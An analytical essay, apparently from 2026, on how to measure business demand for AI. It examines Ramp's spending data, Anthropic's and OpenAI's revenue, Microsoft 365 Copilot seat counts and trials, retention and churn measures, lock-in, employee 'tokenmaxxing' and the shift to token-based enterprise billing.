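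Ramp attributed its first revision of the July figure to transactions that arrived late. The second revision was much larger, and late transactions seem unlikely to explain all of it. New customers may have changed which firms made up the top 1%. With only a few hundred firms in that group, even a modest change in membership can move the median. Individual bills are also erratic. Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026) found that the biggest spenders' costs jump by 50% or more in about one month in four.

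Late transactions also make a new month look weak beside older months, whose figures have had time to include them. Comparing only first estimates is fairer, and on that basis August's fall was under 3%, from $7,400 to $7,205.

Changes in method can affect the figures more than late receipts do. In May 2026 several outlets, including Axios in *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), reported that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in business adoption, with April figures of 34.4% for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI. A month later Ramp changed its method to capture more large company contracts, as its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains, and put Anthropic at 41% and OpenAI at 39.5% for May. Subtracting the monthly changes Ramp reported gives April figures of 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI, so under the new method OpenAI still led in April and Anthropic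 passed it in May.

The overall adoption rate has been steadier. Ramp's current table shows the September 2026 rate 12.1 points above the rate a year earlier. That implies a rate of 43.8% for September 2025, the same figure Ramp published at the time.

Holidays may also explain the August dip in AI spending. Ramp noted that many engineers take time off that month and that spending had also dipped around November and December. Time off can lower spending because AI agents mostly don't work around the clock by themselves. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sundays accounted for 6.3% of weekly token use in the third quarter of 2026, down from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025. An even spread over the week would give 14.3%. Ramp's card transactions follow almost the same pattern, with 6.5% on Sundays.

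The calendar could explain part of August's fall. July 2026 had 23 weekdays and August had 21. If Saturdays are as quiet as Sundays, that difference would lower token use by about 5%, or about half that after allowing for the Independence Day holiday. Vacations would lower it further. Price cuts probably explain some of the rest, since Ramp reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced several around that time.

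### What AI developers' revenue adds

Developers' own accounts cover customers missing from Ramp's data, including foreign companies and large corporations that use other payment systems. Anthropic's filing reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. SaaStr breaks this down into $4.72 billion in the first quarter, $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 145% to 47%, and the quarterly increase fell from $6.84 billion to $5.40 billion.

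The filing helps check the August headlines. Anthropic reported a run rate (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $65 billion at the end of July, or about $5.4 billion a month. SaaStr estimates from that and the quarterly total that revenue grew by 3 to 4% a month in August and September. So the August fall among Ramp's heaviest spenders didn't mean that Anthropic's total sales were falling, though both sources suggest slower growth than in the spring.

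SaaStr blames the slowdown mainly on price cuts. It cites an estimate that they cost Anthropic about $600 million in the third quarter. Revenue grew by $1.44 billion less that quarter than in the previous one, so the cuts would explain less than half of the shortfall. Holidays seem to be a smaller factor. SaaStr puts the December dip at about 20% for two weeks, or 3% of a quarter's revenue, while the shortfall was about 8%. Demand may also have grown more slowly, but revenue alone can't show whether customers found fewer new uses for AI or met the same needs with fewer tokens.

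OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that its revenue from businesses had grown 32% between June and July, according to Roytburg. Over the same month, the share of Ramp's customers paying OpenAI rose by only 0.23 percentage points. If Ramp's customers are at all typical, most of that growth came from existing customers spending more, which is stronger evidence of usefulness than a burst of first purchases would be. However, a company can easily pick a favorable month when it reports a one-month growth rate or a run rate.

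Total revenue also combines people who pay for their own ChatGPT subscriptions with companies that buy for their staff. It leaves out consumer surplus, which is what users gain beyond the price they pay. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts that gain at $172 billion a year for American users of generative AI.

Resale makes it harder to trace a payment to a satisfied user. Cursor, a coding tool built on other companies' models, went from $1 million to $2 billion in annual revenue in 26 months, according to Ramp. If a customer pays such a firm $100 and the firm pays a model developer $70, the two companies' sales total $170, though the customer spent only $100. A reseller chasing growth may buy $120 worth of tokens to serve a customer who pays $100. The developer's revenue then exceeds what the customer was willing to pay, and the reseller's investors cover the difference.

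Long contracts show what buyers expected to need when they signed. According to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, has a backlog of future orders that relies on Nvidia and on a $21 billion commitment from Meta. Meta may need all of that capacity, but the commitment is evidence only that it expected to.

AI companies also buy a lot from one another, sometimes with the seller's help. Rike and Buchanan report that in October 2026 the chip maker Broadcom arranged and backed a $63 billion financing package so that Anthropic could buy Broadcom's chips. The purchases are a cost to Anthropic, so they don't inflate its revenue, but they do raise Broadcom's sales. Anyone who estimates demand for AI by adding up sales across the industry will count them well before any outside customer has paid for the work the chips are meant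 to do.

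## Licences bought and licences used: the case of Microsoft 365 Copilot

A company that buys AI by the seat pays the same whether an employee uses it every day or never opens it, so payment records like Ramp's don't show how much it is used. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a good product for studying the difference between buying licences and using them. It is an AI assistant that works inside Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Companies have been able to buy it since November 2023, at a list price of $30 per employee a month on top of their ordinary Microsoft 365 subscription. Microsoft 365 subscribers get a more limited chatbot, Copilot Chat, at no extra charge.

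Suppose a company buys 1,000 Copilot seats at list price, for $30,000 a month. There are at least four ways to count its users (the numbers here are invented).

| Count | What it means | People | Monthly cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats sold | The company pays for them | 1,000 | $30 |
| Seats assigned | A named employee has the licence | 900 | $33 |
| Monthly users | The employee used Copilot at least once that month | 600 | $50 |
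| Habitual users | The employee uses it on most working days | 250 | $120 |

Microsoft earns the same $30,000 in every row. The customer's return depends mostly on the last row, because an employee who tried Copilot once in March and then forgot about it still counts as a monthly user for March.

### How many seats Microsoft has sold

Microsoft gave no seat count for Copilot for more than two years after its launch. On the company's January 2026 earnings call, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, reported 15 million paid Copilot seats. Microsoft had more than 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 seats. It reported over 20 million Copilot seats on its April 2026 call and over 30 million on its July 2026 call.

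| Date (2026) | Paid Copilot seats | Commercial Microsoft 365 seats | Share with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 15 million | over 450 million | 3.3% |
| April | over 20 million | over 450 million (January figure) | 4.4% |
| July | over 30 million | about 464 million (estimate) | 6.5% |
| October | not disclosed | 470 million | unknown |

The July estimate comes from *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026), an analysis by an independent publication for system administrators. It extends the January figure using Microsoft's reported growth of 6% a year. The October base comes from *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026). Microsoft gave no new Copilot user numbers that month, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). Copilot would need 47 million seats to reach 10% of the October base.

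Paid seats therefore doubled in six months, but more than nine in ten Microsoft 365 seats still had no paid Copilot licence. Analysts have tended to emphasise only one of these facts. When Copilot had 15 million paid seats, Greg DeMichillie of Directions on Microsoft, a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, compared that number with the roughly 35 million paying users OpenAI had claimed the previous summer. *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) reports that he concluded Office wasn't much of an advantage in getting people to pay for AI. But most of OpenAI's paying users were consumers, who can subscribe without asking an IT department.

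The share is also low partly because Microsoft's 450 million seats include "frontline" workers, such as shop and warehouse staff, who may write few documents. Microsoft says that this group and small businesses account for most of its seat growth. It doesn't publish the split between office and frontline workers, but if office workers held only half the seats, 30 million Copilot seats would cover about 13% of them.

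### What Microsoft reports about use

Microsoft reported good news about Copilot use on every earnings call in 2026, nearly all of it as growth rates. In January, daily users were up tenfold in a year. In April, queries per user were up nearly 20% in a quarter. Millward reports that by October daily users had risen nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year.

Growth rates of this kind are compatible with almost any level of use. A tenfold rise in daily users could be from 100,000 to 1 million or from 1 million to 10 million. With 15 million paid seats, the first would mean that 7% of seat holders used Copilot on a given day, and the second 67%. Microsoft also didn't say whether its daily users included people on the free Copilot Chat, who it said outnumber paid seats by "multiples".

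Microsoft said in April that weekly engagement with Copilot had reached the level of Outlook, and in July that it was on par with Outlook and Teams, but it didn't define engagement. Suppose that 300 of a company's 1,000 seat holders open Copilot on four days a week, while 950 open Outlook on four days a week. Engagement per active user is identical, although Outlook has more than three times as many users. Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* carefully defines several other measures in its footnotes, but the footnote for this one only cites the earnings call.

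Microsoft defines "high usage" as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a month. It reports that the time from deployment to high usage has fallen from months to days. That is probably a real improvement, since a tool that staff ignored wouldn't reach that level. But one query a month is enough to count as active, and the reported time leaves out customers that never reach high usage.

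The one large absolute number concerns Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, which records Copilot interactions for auditors. The running total rose from 35 billion in April to just over 50 billion in July. Spread over an average of 25 million paid seats, the extra 15 billion records come to about 600 per seat, or nine per working day. Deliberate use must be well below that. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cloud Revenues Reach $54.5 Billion in FY26 Q3* (2026) explains that Purview logs each prompt and each response, and that many records come from automatic events, such as Word summarising a document without being asked. If the total includes use of the free chatbot, the figure per paid seat is lower still. The total is also a little suspect, because in January Microsoft described 24 billion as a single quarter's interactions, which is hard to reconcile with 35 billion "to date"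 three months later unless use had fallen sharply.

Microsoft has never published the share of paid seats that employees use, whether daily, weekly or monthly. Later figures may be even harder to interpret. *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'* (Foley, 2026) describes a new app that merges the consumer Copilot with the workplace one, and a count of its users could mix people whose employers pay with people who pay nothing. Microsoft combined these groups on its October 2025 call, when it reported 150 million monthly users across all its Copilots, including the consumer ones.

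### What else moves seats

Some of the growth came from a few very large purchases. Accenture's 740,000 seats, Microsoft's largest Copilot sale at the time, made up 3.7% of the April total. On the July call, Microsoft named NHS England (505,000 staff), EY (400,000), KPMG (276,000), HSBC (200,000) and ten other organisations with at least 60,000 seats each. Together these come to about 2 million, or a fifth of the quarter's increase, if all of them were new that quarter. Most of the growth therefore came from elsewhere, but the named deals show that a large seat count can reflect few decisions, since a head office's purchase for 400,000 people is evidence of only one buyer's opinion. Several of these buyers, including Accenture, EY and KPMG, also sell advice on using AI, which gives them a reason to be seen using it themselves.

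A discount lowers the value that a purchase implies. If an employee's time costs $60 an hour, a seat at $30 a month pays for itself by saving 30 minutes a month, and a seat at $15 by saving 15 minutes. Foley mentions recent discounting, and Microsoft 365 for IT Pros expects that customers of Accenture's size pay far less than list price. At list price, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year. The true figure is surely lower, but nobody outside Microsoft knows by how much. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros also points out that the jump to 30 million came in the last quarter of Microsoft's financial year, when large deals tend to close and buyers get whatever discounts are available.

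Bundles also make seat counts harder to interpret. In the spring of 2026 Microsoft began selling E7, a package that combines Copilot with its security products, its E5 office suite and software for managing AI agents. Within two months customers had bought "millions" of E7 seats. A firm that bought E7 for the security products would get Copilot too. Microsoft didn't say how many of the 30 million Copilot seats came through E7. If 3 million did, the bundle would account for 30% of that quarter's growth.

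Microsoft was due to remove the free version of Copilot from Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote on 15 April 2026 for customers with more than 2,000 Microsoft 365 seats, according to *Major M365 Copilot Changes Coming April 15* (Berry, 2026). Their unlicensed staff would keep Copilot in Outlook and in the separate Copilot app, but could no longer use it to write and edit inside the other four programs. Microsoft gave no reason. Berry thought the company probably wanted to sell more licences, and noted that the change could raise the adoption numbers by the end of June.

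The count then rose by 10 million in a single quarter, twice the previous quarter's increase. The timing fits Berry's suggestion, but E7, year-end deals and better products arrived in the same months, and no public figures separate the effects of these possible causes. If firms paid to get the lost features back, that would be fairly good evidence that their staff valued those features. But it would be poor evidence of growth in use, because many of the "new" seats would belong to people who were already using Copilot for free.

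### Three government trials

Some of the best independent evidence comes from governments that gave staff licences and measured what happened. Three such trials took place in 2024, with a much weaker version of Copilot than the current one.

In the largest trial, Britain's Government Digital Service gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants in twelve organisations from the end of September to the end of December. Users surveyed for its 2025 report said they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% said they didn't want to go back to working without Copilot.

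The UK's Department for Business and Trade issued 1,000 licences for October to December and also looked at the software's usage records. Users averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. In observed tasks, people with Copilot summarised reports and wrote emails faster. They also made slides faster, but the slides were worse, and their Excel analysis was slower and less accurate. Even so, 72% of users were satisfied or very satisfied. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, although it had collected little data on this.

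These two results are hard to reconcile. If civil servants across government used Copilot about as often as those in the business department, each action would have had to save about 23 minutes on average to save 26 minutes a day. Some actions, such as summarising a long meeting that someone missed, might well save that much, but it looks too high as an average. A likely explanation is that people overestimated the time they saved.

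The Australian Treasury ran a smaller trial, with 218 staff over 14 weeks, and surveyed them before and after. They used Copilot less often than they had expected. The Treasury nevertheless estimated that a mid-level employee would need to save only about 13 minutes a week on valuable work to cover the cost of the licence. A licence can therefore be worth buying even if it is used little, because it costs little compared with a salary.

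Copilot has changed a great deal since then. In April 2026 Microsoft made Agent Mode, in which Copilot carries out multi-step edits, the default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. In June it released Cowork, which takes on whole tasks and returns finished results. The disappointing Excel result is therefore no guide to what Copilot can do with a spreadsheet today. Counts of actions have also become less comparable, since a single request to Cowork might replace a dozen prompts to the 2024 version, and the logs could show less use by an employee who got more done. The gap between the surveys and the logs is still relevant, because it had little to do with how good the model was.

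A more recent trial contributed directly to a purchase. Microsoft said in July that NHS England was rolling Copilot out to 505,000 staff after a trial found that it saved an average of 43 minutes a day. Microsoft didn't say how the trial measured the time saved.

Even at the older figure of 26 minutes a day, an employee would save about 8.7 hours over 20 working days. At $40 an hour, that is worth nearly $350 a month, more than eleven times the list price, so any firm that believed the figure should buy a seat for every office worker. As of July, most apparently hadn't. Slow budgets and security reviews explain part of this, and some firms were buying other AI tools instead. But the buyers' reluctance also suggests that they heavily discount self-reported savings, or doubt that scattered minutes add up to usable time.

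### What a seat count can support

Microsoft's 30 million Copilot seats show that large organisations have moved well beyond small pilots, and that Microsoft can sell AI on a scale few companies have matched. They don't give even a firm lower bound on the value buyers expected, because the prices are private and some seats may have been sold in packages. They also don't show whether Copilot became twice as useful between January and July, or whether the buyers will renew.

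It would help more than all the growth rates to know what share of paid seats held for at least six months are used for a deliberate request on three or more days in a typical week. If that share were 25%, the July total would represent about 7.5 million habitual users, and if it were 75%, 22.5 million. Leaving out the first six months would keep new customers from distorting the figure. Publishing it separately for bundled and standalone seats would show whether people who got Copilot as part of a package use it as much as those whose employer chose it. Microsoft must already hold most of the records, since it can tell how many days a customer takes to pass 80% monthly use.

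## Renewals, cancellations and lock-in

A company deciding whether to renew an AI contract has seen how often the system succeeds on the company's work and how long staff spend checking the output. So if the company is free to leave, its renewal is better evidence of usefulness than its first order.

Even an experienced buyer may know only the tool it bought. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) mentions an earlier survey in which Microsoft Copilot's net promoter score among software developers fell by 48 points after they tried Cursor. The score is the percentage of users keen to recommend a product minus the percentage unhappy with it. Some of those developers would presumably have been content to renew Copilot if they had never tried Cursor.

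### Churn, gross retention and net retention

Suppliers use three main measures of how well they keep customers. Each covers only the customers a supplier had at the start of a period.

**customer churn = customers who left / customers at the start**

**gross revenue retention = (starting revenue − revenue lost to cancellations and cutbacks) / starting revenue**

**net revenue retention = (starting revenue − those losses + extra spending by customers who stayed) / starting revenue**

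The measures can give very different impressions of the same customers. Here is an invented group of six.

| Customer | Monthly payment at the start | Monthly payment a year later |
|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 |
| B | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $50 |
| D | $100 | $100 |
| E | $100 | $100 |
| F | $100 | $500 |
| Total | $600 | $750 |

Two of the six customers left, so customer churn is 33%. The cancellations and C's cutback cost the supplier $250, which makes gross retention $350 / $600, or 58%. F's extra $400 raises net retention to $750 / $600, or 125%. An investor who saw only the net figure might think the customers were very satisfied, even though half of them left or cut back.

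Anthropic's net retention of about 900% is therefore weak evidence of how many customers it lost. Customers who had accounted for half the revenue could have left, if the others now spend eighteen times as much as before. Losing small customers would barely change the figure. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, about 40 million of them bring in 26% of revenue, so if 10 million typical ones cancelled, revenue would fall by only 6.5%. Still, growth on that scale is strong evidence that the large customers found many more uses for the models. In June 2026, before Anthropic disclosed the number, PitchBook (2026) estimated net retention at only 140 to 170%.

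### What 4% a month means

In February 2026 Ramp reported that around 4% of businesses cancelled their OpenAI subscriptions or contracts each month, and that the rate for Anthropic was nearly identical. If 4% of the remaining customers leave every month, the share left after a year is:

**0.96^12 = 0.61, or 61%**

A 4% monthly loss adds up to 39% over a year, rather than 48% (4% times 12), because the 4% applies to a smaller group each month. Rounding also matters, since a monthly rate of 3.5% would leave 65% of customers after a year and 4.5% would leave 58%.

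Churn is rarely constant, because the customers most likely to leave tend to leave early. Suppose that of 100 new customers, 90 have a real use for the product and a 1% chance of leaving each month, while ten are just curious and have a 31% chance. About four leave in the first month, a churn rate of 4%. After a year about 80 remain, compared with 61 if churn had stayed at 4%, and monthly churn has fallen to about 1% even though no customer has come to like the product more.

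A supplier's overall churn rate therefore depends on how many of its customers are new. Ramp's figures show that the share of businesses that were Anthropic customers rose from one in 25 to about one in five in the year to January 2026, so roughly four fifths of its customers had probably joined within the year. OpenAI's customers had probably been with it longer on average. If new customers are more likely to leave, Anthropic should have had higher churn. The similar rates suggest that Anthropic was keeping customers better than OpenAI did at the same stage, although a figure of "around 4%" is too rough to confirm this.

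Ramp's churn rate may also describe small customers better than large ones. When Ramp reported in May that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company's big corporate projects "are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card." Ramp's data include bills as well as card payments, but the churn rate dates from before Ramp changed its method to capture more large contracts.

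### Retention over time and against ordinary software

Ramp found that more than 80% of companies that subscribed to an AI product in 2024 were still subscribed at the end of the year, up from barely half in 2022.

The 80% retention may be consistent with 4% monthly churn, even though churn at that rate would leave only 61% of customers after a year. A firm that subscribed in November had to stay for only a month or so to count as retained at the end of the year. If equal numbers of firms had joined each month and 4% of the remaining customers had left each month, 81% would still have been subscribed in December. By the same calculation, retention of 50% in 2022 corresponds to monthly churn of about 14%. The 2022 customers were unusual, though, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that November.

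Ramp attributes the improvement to a wider choice of products that fit companies' needs, better products, and a growing belief that every company must spend something on AI. Only the first two reasons relate to usefulness.

Contracts have also grown. Ramp put the average AI contract at about $39,000 in 2023 and $530,000 in 2025, and Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that the average reached $1 million in 2026. Larger contracts from companies that already know the product would be good evidence of usefulness, but these averages combine renewals with first purchases. A few very large buyers can also raise the average, as can longer terms, even at the same annual price. In 2025, many of the largest contracts were with companies other than the leading model developers, for products such as customer service agents.

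Poyar's *The AI churn wave* compared about 200 "AI-native" companies with 2,700 business software companies and 600 consumer software companies. It left out companies with less than $250,000 in annual recurring revenue, because retention figures for very young firms are unreliable. In 2025, median net retention was 82% for business software, 49% for consumer software and 48% for the AI companies. The AI companies' disadvantage was mostly in cheap products.

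| Monthly price of the AI product | Gross retention | Net retention | Compared with business software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $250 | 70% | 85% | About the same |
| $50 to $249 | 45% | 61% | 15 points worse |
| Under $50 | 23% | 32% | 20 points worse |

Poyar's explanation for the cheap products is that every AI request costs the supplier money, so AI companies ask for payment sooner than ordinary software companies, which can afford long free trials. Someone who pays $20 to try an AI product and gives up is counted in the churn figures, while someone who gives up during a free trial of ordinary software is not. Some of the gap would therefore exist even if the products were equally useful.

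The AI companies' median gross retention rose from 27% in January 2025 to 40% in September. Poyar suspects that many of the early "tourists", like the curious customers in the example above, had left by then, so the rise isn't clear evidence of better products. He is the analyst-in-residence at ChartMogul, which sells subscription analytics and benefits when software companies worry about churn.

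The best-known AI suppliers have done much better than Poyar's median company. Using Ramp's card data from early 2024, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz found median net retention of 129% among popular AI vendors, compared with about 125% for the top quarter of software companies. Vendors become popular partly by keeping their customers, so the 129% figure is not a fair estimate for AI products in general.

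### Contracts that delay or hide a decision

A disappointed customer with an annual contract can't leave until the contract ends. If every customer has one and the renewal dates are spread evenly over the year, only a twelfth, or 8.3%, can leave in any month. Monthly churn of 4% would then mean that 48% of the customers who could leave did. If all the customers paid monthly, the same churn would mean that only 4% of those who could leave did. A fairer measure divides cancellations by the number of contracts that came up for renewal.

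Evidence from longer contracts can be years out of date. A company that signed a three-year deal at the end of 2024 is still paying at the end of 2026 based on its opinion of 2024's models.

Renewal dates also cluster around the start of budget years. Suppose a supplier loses 20% of its customers a year, and half of all contracts end on 31 December. It will lose 10% of its customers at the new year and about 0.9% in each of the other months. A journalist who compared January with November would see losses rise about elevenfold, although customers were no less satisfied. Comparing each January with the previous one avoids this.

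Automatic renewal has the opposite effect, since a company can keep paying for something it no longer uses. The economists Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney detected this in consumer subscriptions by looking at what happens when a bank replaces a payment card. The customer has to enter the new number to keep a subscription going, and cancellations jump. Many of those customers had evidently been paying out of inattention. A card company such as Ramp could run the same test on business subscriptions to AI.

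Prepaid commitments can hide disuse for longer. A firm that commits to spend $1 million in return for a discount, but needs only $400,000 worth of tokens, still looks like a $1 million customer until the contract ends. It may also use up the balance on low-value work, because those tokens cost it nothing extra.

Poyar reports that net retention is 10 to 20 percentage points higher on annual plans than on monthly ones. He thinks customers on annual plans have more time and more reason to learn the product. Customers who already expect to stay are also likely to choose annual plans. He also describes suppliers that count a contract as recurring revenue even though the customer can leave after three months, and 70 to 80% of such customers do.

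These delays probably matter less for Anthropic than for most software companies, because 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage charges. Sacra puts its contracted future revenue at $13.8 billion at the end of September, less than the $16.96 billion it earned in the previous three months. American accounting rules let companies leave some short contracts out of that total, but most of Anthropic's customers could evidently cut their spending quickly. A customer that pays by usage can stop sending requests, or cap its staff's use mid-contract, without ever formally cancelling, so revenue retention is a better guide here than a count of customers.

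### When staying doesn't mean satisfaction

Lock-in can keep a customer paying even when its contract allows it to leave. In a 2007 research survey on lock-in, the economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer describe how suppliers compete for new customers with low prices, then charge them more once switching would be expensive. A renewal at a higher price may therefore mean that the product has become more valuable to the customer, or only that leaving has become more expensive.

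For a firm choosing between two AI suppliers, switching pays if:

**yearly gain from the better system × years the advantage lasts > cost of switching**

If a rival's system would be worth $20,000 a year more to the firm and switching would cost $30,000, the rival has to stay ahead for at least 18 months for the firm to recover the cost. AI companies often overtake one another within a few months, so the firm may sensibly stay with a system it knows to be worse, expecting its own supplier to catch up.

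How hard it is to switch suppliers depends on what the firm has bought. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) argues that changing AI models is much easier than changing payroll or customer-record software. In Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Kharazian writes that the pace of development "overrides the typical forces of vendor stickiness." But Wang, Kahl and Xu of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, conclude from a survey of 100 executives at large companies that switching costs are rising. They found many companies still using OpenAI's older models because those models "work well enough". Both accounts can be true, because Ramp's customers include many small firms that can replace a chatbot in an afternoon, while a large company may have to repeat its tests and security reviews.

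Bundles create another kind of lock-in. A company that wants to drop Gemini or Copilot may have to give up or renegotiate a package that includes its email and documents. In the survey, 65% of the executives preferred to buy AI from existing suppliers when they could, citing trust, integration and simpler purchasing. So high retention for a bundled assistant is weaker evidence of usefulness than the same retention for a product that customers buy separately.

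Brand preference can resemble lock-in. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* judged Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents to be roughly comparable in early 2026, though OpenAI's was cheaper and scored better on some benchmarks. Anthropic was still growing faster, despite limits on customers' usage. Kharazian wondered whether Claude had simply become "cool". Alternatively, programmers may have noticed advantages that the benchmarks missed. Retention figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

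None of these forces fully protects a useless product. A firm that would find it expensive to switch to a rival can still cancel a system that loses money and buy nothing in its place. But if the firm has dismantled its old way of working, for instance by cutting the staff who used to do the job, it may be locked in to AI as well as to a supplier.

### Where departing customers go

A customer who cancels one AI product may be switching to a better one, in which case the cancellation is evidence against the supplier but in favour of AI. The Information reported that companies were cancelling subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT in mid-2025, while their spending on connecting their own software to AI models kept rising. A firm that moved its staff from ChatGPT to the Gemini or Copilot features included with its office software would disappear from Ramp's count of AI buyers, even if those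 staff used AI as much as before.

Some customers change supplier for reasons unrelated to quality. According to Sacra, the legal software company Spellbook moved much of its model spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. In a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, organisations' top reasons for changing models were security and safety (46%), price (44%), performance (42%) and new capabilities (41%) (quoted in Willison, 2024). Suppliers also drop customers. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and expelling them would count as churn.

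Firms could have been switching from OpenAI to Anthropic even though the two had the same churn rate, contrary to what Ramp argued in February 2026. At 4% a month, OpenAI was losing customers equal to about 1.5% of all the businesses in Ramp's data. Anthropic needed new customers equal to about 3.5% of those businesses to replace its own losses and grow as it did in January, so up to two fifths of its new customers could have come from OpenAI. Ramp's better evidence against switching is that 79% of Anthropic's customers were also paying OpenAI, so at most 21% could have left it.

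By May, Ramp was reporting that 43% of Anthropic's customers had "switched" from another AI supplier. Its adoption figures then imply that about two thirds of Anthropic's customers still paid OpenAI, so some of the 43% must have come from suppliers other than OpenAI or kept paying their old supplier. jingwho's dashboard *The Great AI Switching*, built on Ramp's data, similarly counts a customer as coming "from a rival" if it used another provider first, whether or not it cancelled that provider's service.

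A better test would follow each firm after its contract came up for renewal. Suppose of 100 such firms, 70 renew, 18 start paying another AI supplier, 7 move to a free or bundled assistant, and 5 stop using AI. The supplier has kept 70% of its customers, but 95% still use AI. Ramp could track much of this because it can see a firm's payments to every supplier. It would need a survey to separate the firms using free or bundled assistants from those that had stopped using AI.

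In February 2026, the share of Ramp's customers paying OpenAI fell by 1.5 percentage points, the largest monthly fall for any model company up to that point. Over the same month, the share paying for any AI rose from 46.8% to 47.6%. These totals suggest that customers were not giving up on AI in general, though new buyers may have offset some who stopped paying for it.

Researchers could then divide the same firms by how hard it would be for them to switch. If 90% of the firms with deeply integrated systems renewed and only 65% of those using a chatbot in a browser did, the difference might come from lock-in or from usefulness, since firms tend to integrate the systems that work best for them. To help separate these explanations, researchers could compare firms doing similar tasks and record how hard it would be to switch at the time of purchase, before the firm knows how well the system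 works. *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect* (Aubakirova, 2025) studies retention on OpenRouter, a service where users can choose among hundreds of models.

The comparison would be cleaner if switching suddenly became easier. If a supplier's customers gained an easy way to transfer their instructions and data to a rival, most of those who had stayed for the product's quality would remain, while customers who had stayed because switching was hard would start to leave.

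## Usage targets, budget overruns and spending caps in 2026

A company can spend less on AI without leaving its supplier by limiting how much its staff use it. Many large companies set such limits in 2026, some only months after urging staff to use as much AI as possible. A price rise or a badly planned budget can lead to these limits even when the tools have not disappointed their buyers.

### When employers rewarded AI use

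A group of Amazon employees built KiroRank, an informal dashboard that ranked employees by their AI use, according to Business Insider's *Amazon Shuts Down AI Leaderboard After Employee ‘Tokenmaxxing’* (2026). The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that Amazon also had an official target of getting more than 80% of its developers to use AI.

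Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in May that some Amazon staff were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. This is known as "tokenmaxxing", slang for using as many tokens as possible, whether or not the work is worth doing. Amazon shut the dashboard down later that month. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff: "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

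Landymore (2026) reports in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. Meta also had a leaderboard, which it later dropped. Ramp reports that the language-learning company Duolingo backed away from judging staff on their AI use.

Usage targets can make sense at first, because people can't discover what a tool is good for until they try it. But once staff benefit from a high usage count, the count no longer shows how useful they find the tool. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistic tends to become unreliable once people use it for control.

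Suppose 100 engineers each use 10 million tokens a month on real work, or 1 billion in total. Their employer starts ranking them by token use, and 20 of them set agents to pointless tasks that use another 100 million tokens each. Usage triples to 3 billion tokens while useful work stays the same, and those 20 engineers take the top 20 places. If the employer then scraps the ranking and the pointless tasks stop, usage falls by two thirds, again with no change in useful work.

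Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the growth in AI usage in 2026 was padding. Amazon has since switched from counting tokens to counting "normalised deployments", according to LatestLY's *Amazon AI Leaderboard Shut Down*. The new metric measures released software, which is closer to what the company wants, though staff might still inflate it by splitting one release into several.

### From flat fees to paying by the token

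In April 2026 Anthropic changed how it charges large companies for Claude. Customers had paid a flat fee of up to $200 per user a month, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic shifts Claude Enterprise to usage-based billing* (2026). Under the new plan they pay about $20 per user for access, plus a charge for tokens. Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan* confirms that the access fee includes no usage and that customers pay standard rates for every token. The new contracts also require a minimum monthly spend, according to CFOtech Australia's *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* (2026).

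Here is how the change affects the monthly bills of four hypothetical employees, assuming the old fee was $200 and the new one is $20.

| Employee | Tokens used | Old bill | New bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light user | $30 | $200 | $50 |
| Moderate user | $180 | $200 | $200 |
| Heavy user | $580 | $200 | $600 |
| Very heavy user | $2,000 | $200 | $2,020 |

A company with mostly light users saves money, but one with many programmers running agents could pay several times as much. Shopifreaks cites a licensing consultant's estimate that heavy users' bills could double or triple.

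Flat fees could hide a large subsidy. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that he used about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from Anthropic and the same from OpenAI, while paying each company $100 for an individual subscription. Large companies can no longer buy such plans.

The new billing also changes which tasks are worth doing with AI. Under a flat fee, one more request costs the company nothing, so it can let staff use AI for work worth only 50 cents. If the same request costs $6, the company should want staff to stop. Heavy use under a flat fee was therefore weak evidence that the work was worth the cost of running the AI.

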